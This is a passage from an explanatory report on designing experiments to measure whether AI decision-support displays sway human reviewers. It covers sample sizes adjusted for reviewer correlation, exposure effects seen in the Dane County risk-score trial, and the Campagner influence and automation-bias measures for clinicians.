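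(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.60)² = about 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The formula assumes that all decisions are independent, but some reviewers are stricter than others, so 20 decisions by one person tell the platform less than 20 decisions by different people. If each reviewer makes m decisions and the correlation between two decisions by the same reviewer is ρ, the number has to be multiplied by

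1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 decisions per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1.95, and the platform needs about 690 decisions per layout. The correlation matters a great deal:

| Correlation | Multiply by | Decisions per layout | Reviewers per layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 353 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | about 690 | 35 |
| 0.10 | 2.9 | about 1,020 | 52 |
| 0.20 | 4.8 | about 1,690 | 85 |

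A correlation of 0.05 means that reviewers' personal rates of upholding the rule typically differ from the average by about 11 percentage points, and at 0.20 they differ by about 21. A platform can estimate the correlation from past decisions before it runs the test.

Researchers can also choose a sample size by simulating the experiment instead of using a formula. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a statistical model to a pilot with 57 people and used it to simulate studies of 100 to 500 participants. With 300 participants, the chance of detecting the expected effects was more than 80%.

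A test of this size can still miss effects that matter. If the two layouts produced identical results in 690 decisions each, the true effect could plausibly be as large as 7 points in either direction. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference (70% versus 65%) would take about 2,700 decisions per layout. The platform should decide in advance how large an effect it will tolerate, and call the screen neutral only if the whole interval around the measured difference lies within that limit.

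The platform would need fewer reviewers if each one saw both layouts equally often. A strict reviewer would be strict under both, so her strictness would largely cancel out of the comparison. At a correlation of 0.05, this design would need about 34 reviewers in total instead of 70.

### How the trial itself changes reviewers

The drawback of this saving is that reviewers who see a mixture of screens may not behave like reviewers who see the same one every day. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* examines this problem for judges and risk scores. In its data from the Dane County trial, a single judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who likes to be consistent may pay less attention to the score if she sees it in half of her cases than if she always sees it.

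Suppose a judge would follow 20% of the recommendations she disagreed with if she hardly ever saw any, and 60% if she saw one in every case, with the rate rising steadily in between. Suppose also that following every recommendation would raise her detention rate by 30 percentage points. A trial that shows recommendations in half of her cases would measure an increase of 12 points (40% of 30). A trial that compares a judge who always sees them with an otherwise identical judge who never does would measure 18 points (60% of 30), which is closer to what would happen if the court adopted the tool.

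A trial that shows judges only half of the "high risk" warnings will instead overstate the tool's effect if judges respond less as they see more warnings. Judges may also respond less once they learn that a tool is often wrong, so a platform that plants many wrong AI conclusions in its test could make reviewers unusually sceptical.

These are models of how judges might behave. When the researchers applied them to the Dane County data and divided the cases among imaginary judges, the estimated effect changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The trial's own team had found no significant evidence that one case affected the next. But their test reshuffled the order of the cases, so half of them still had a score, and the test couldn't detect an effect of changing that share.

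A reviewer who sees the rule first on half of her posts may get used to reading both panels before she decides. A test that varies the order this way would then understate the effect of a layout that always puts the rule first.

Repeated use can also change the effect. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 had checked for this. They propose giving some people assistance throughout and others none, while the rest start or stop at different times. Comparing long-time users with people who have just started shows the effect of habit. Comparing people who have just lost the assistance with people who never had it shows whether using it has changed people's unaided judgment.

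This design needs many participants. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, simulated people agreed with the algorithm more often as they used it. To estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising each decision, the new design needed at least about 175 people when past use mattered a lot and about 3,700 when it mattered little. The median trial in their review had 89. A platform with 70 reviewers would probably do better to run a simpler test and repeat it after several months, since the DeepMind raters also responded differently to the same displays with practice.

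Even a trial in a real workplace can become outdated. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, points out that people may rely on an algorithm less if it later gives more false alarms. A platform that retrains its classifier should therefore test the display again.

### Measuring influence on clinicians

A platform that records a provisional decision can also measure how far the AI's conclusions move each reviewer. The influence index of Campagner and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, can be calculated without knowing the right answers, although their measures of automation bias and self-anchoring do require them. The index also corrects for chance agreement, which can be high. For example, a reviewer and an AI that each answer "remove" 90% of the time, independently of each other, would agree on 82% of posts.

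The results for their four medical studies were:

| Study | Clinicians | Final agreement with the AI | Influence index | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 6.94 |

The two bias measures are odds ratios. An automation bias above 1 would mean that clinicians gave up right answers for the AI's wrong ones more often than they kept them. All four automation bias values are well below 1, including the 0.30 for heart traces, which Campagner and colleagues call "particularly high". On the other measure, the 6.94 for MRI scans means that radiologists who were wrong rejected the AI's right answer far more often than they accepted it.

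The X-ray and MRI studies ended with almost the same agreement but very different influence. However, the X-ray index of 0.27 comes from seven orthopaedists who judged 12 images each. The overall MRI index of zero is puzzling, because the index was between 0.03 and 0.18 in every subgroup. Most of the decisions, about 12,000 of 15,000, come from the endoscopy video study. The reported total is 330 clinicians, but the four studies add up to 314.

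On disputed posts, the rule-matching model and the classifier always give opposite answers, so reviewers who move towards one move away from the other. If reviewers uphold the rule in 50 of 100 provisional decisions and 58 of the final ones, the conclusions moved them 8 percentage points towards the rule. The platform can calculate this shift separately for each layout. A shift in both layouts could come from the information in the conclusions, while a difference between the layouts must come from the presentation or chance.

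### What a swap leaves unchanged

A swap test can detect only the effects of features that the platform swaps. If both layouts call the post a "violation", or both require a written explanation for leaving it up, the pressure towards removal is the same in each, so the measured presentation effect can be zero even though both layouts favour removal.

The choice of evidence is harder to test. In the earlier example, the AI showed only three of ten facts about the witness's post, all in favour of leaving it up. Changing the order or colour of those three doesn't show the reviewer the other seven, so the screen passes every swap test even though it favours leaving the post up.

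To test whether a display favours one side, the platform could ask people who haven't seen the AI's selection to search for evidence themselves. It would then show some reviewers the AI's selection and others the human one, in the same layout, and compare how often each group upholds the rule. A difference would show that the choice of evidence affects decisions, and the panel could examine both sets to see what each had left out. The test would miss any facts that neither search found.
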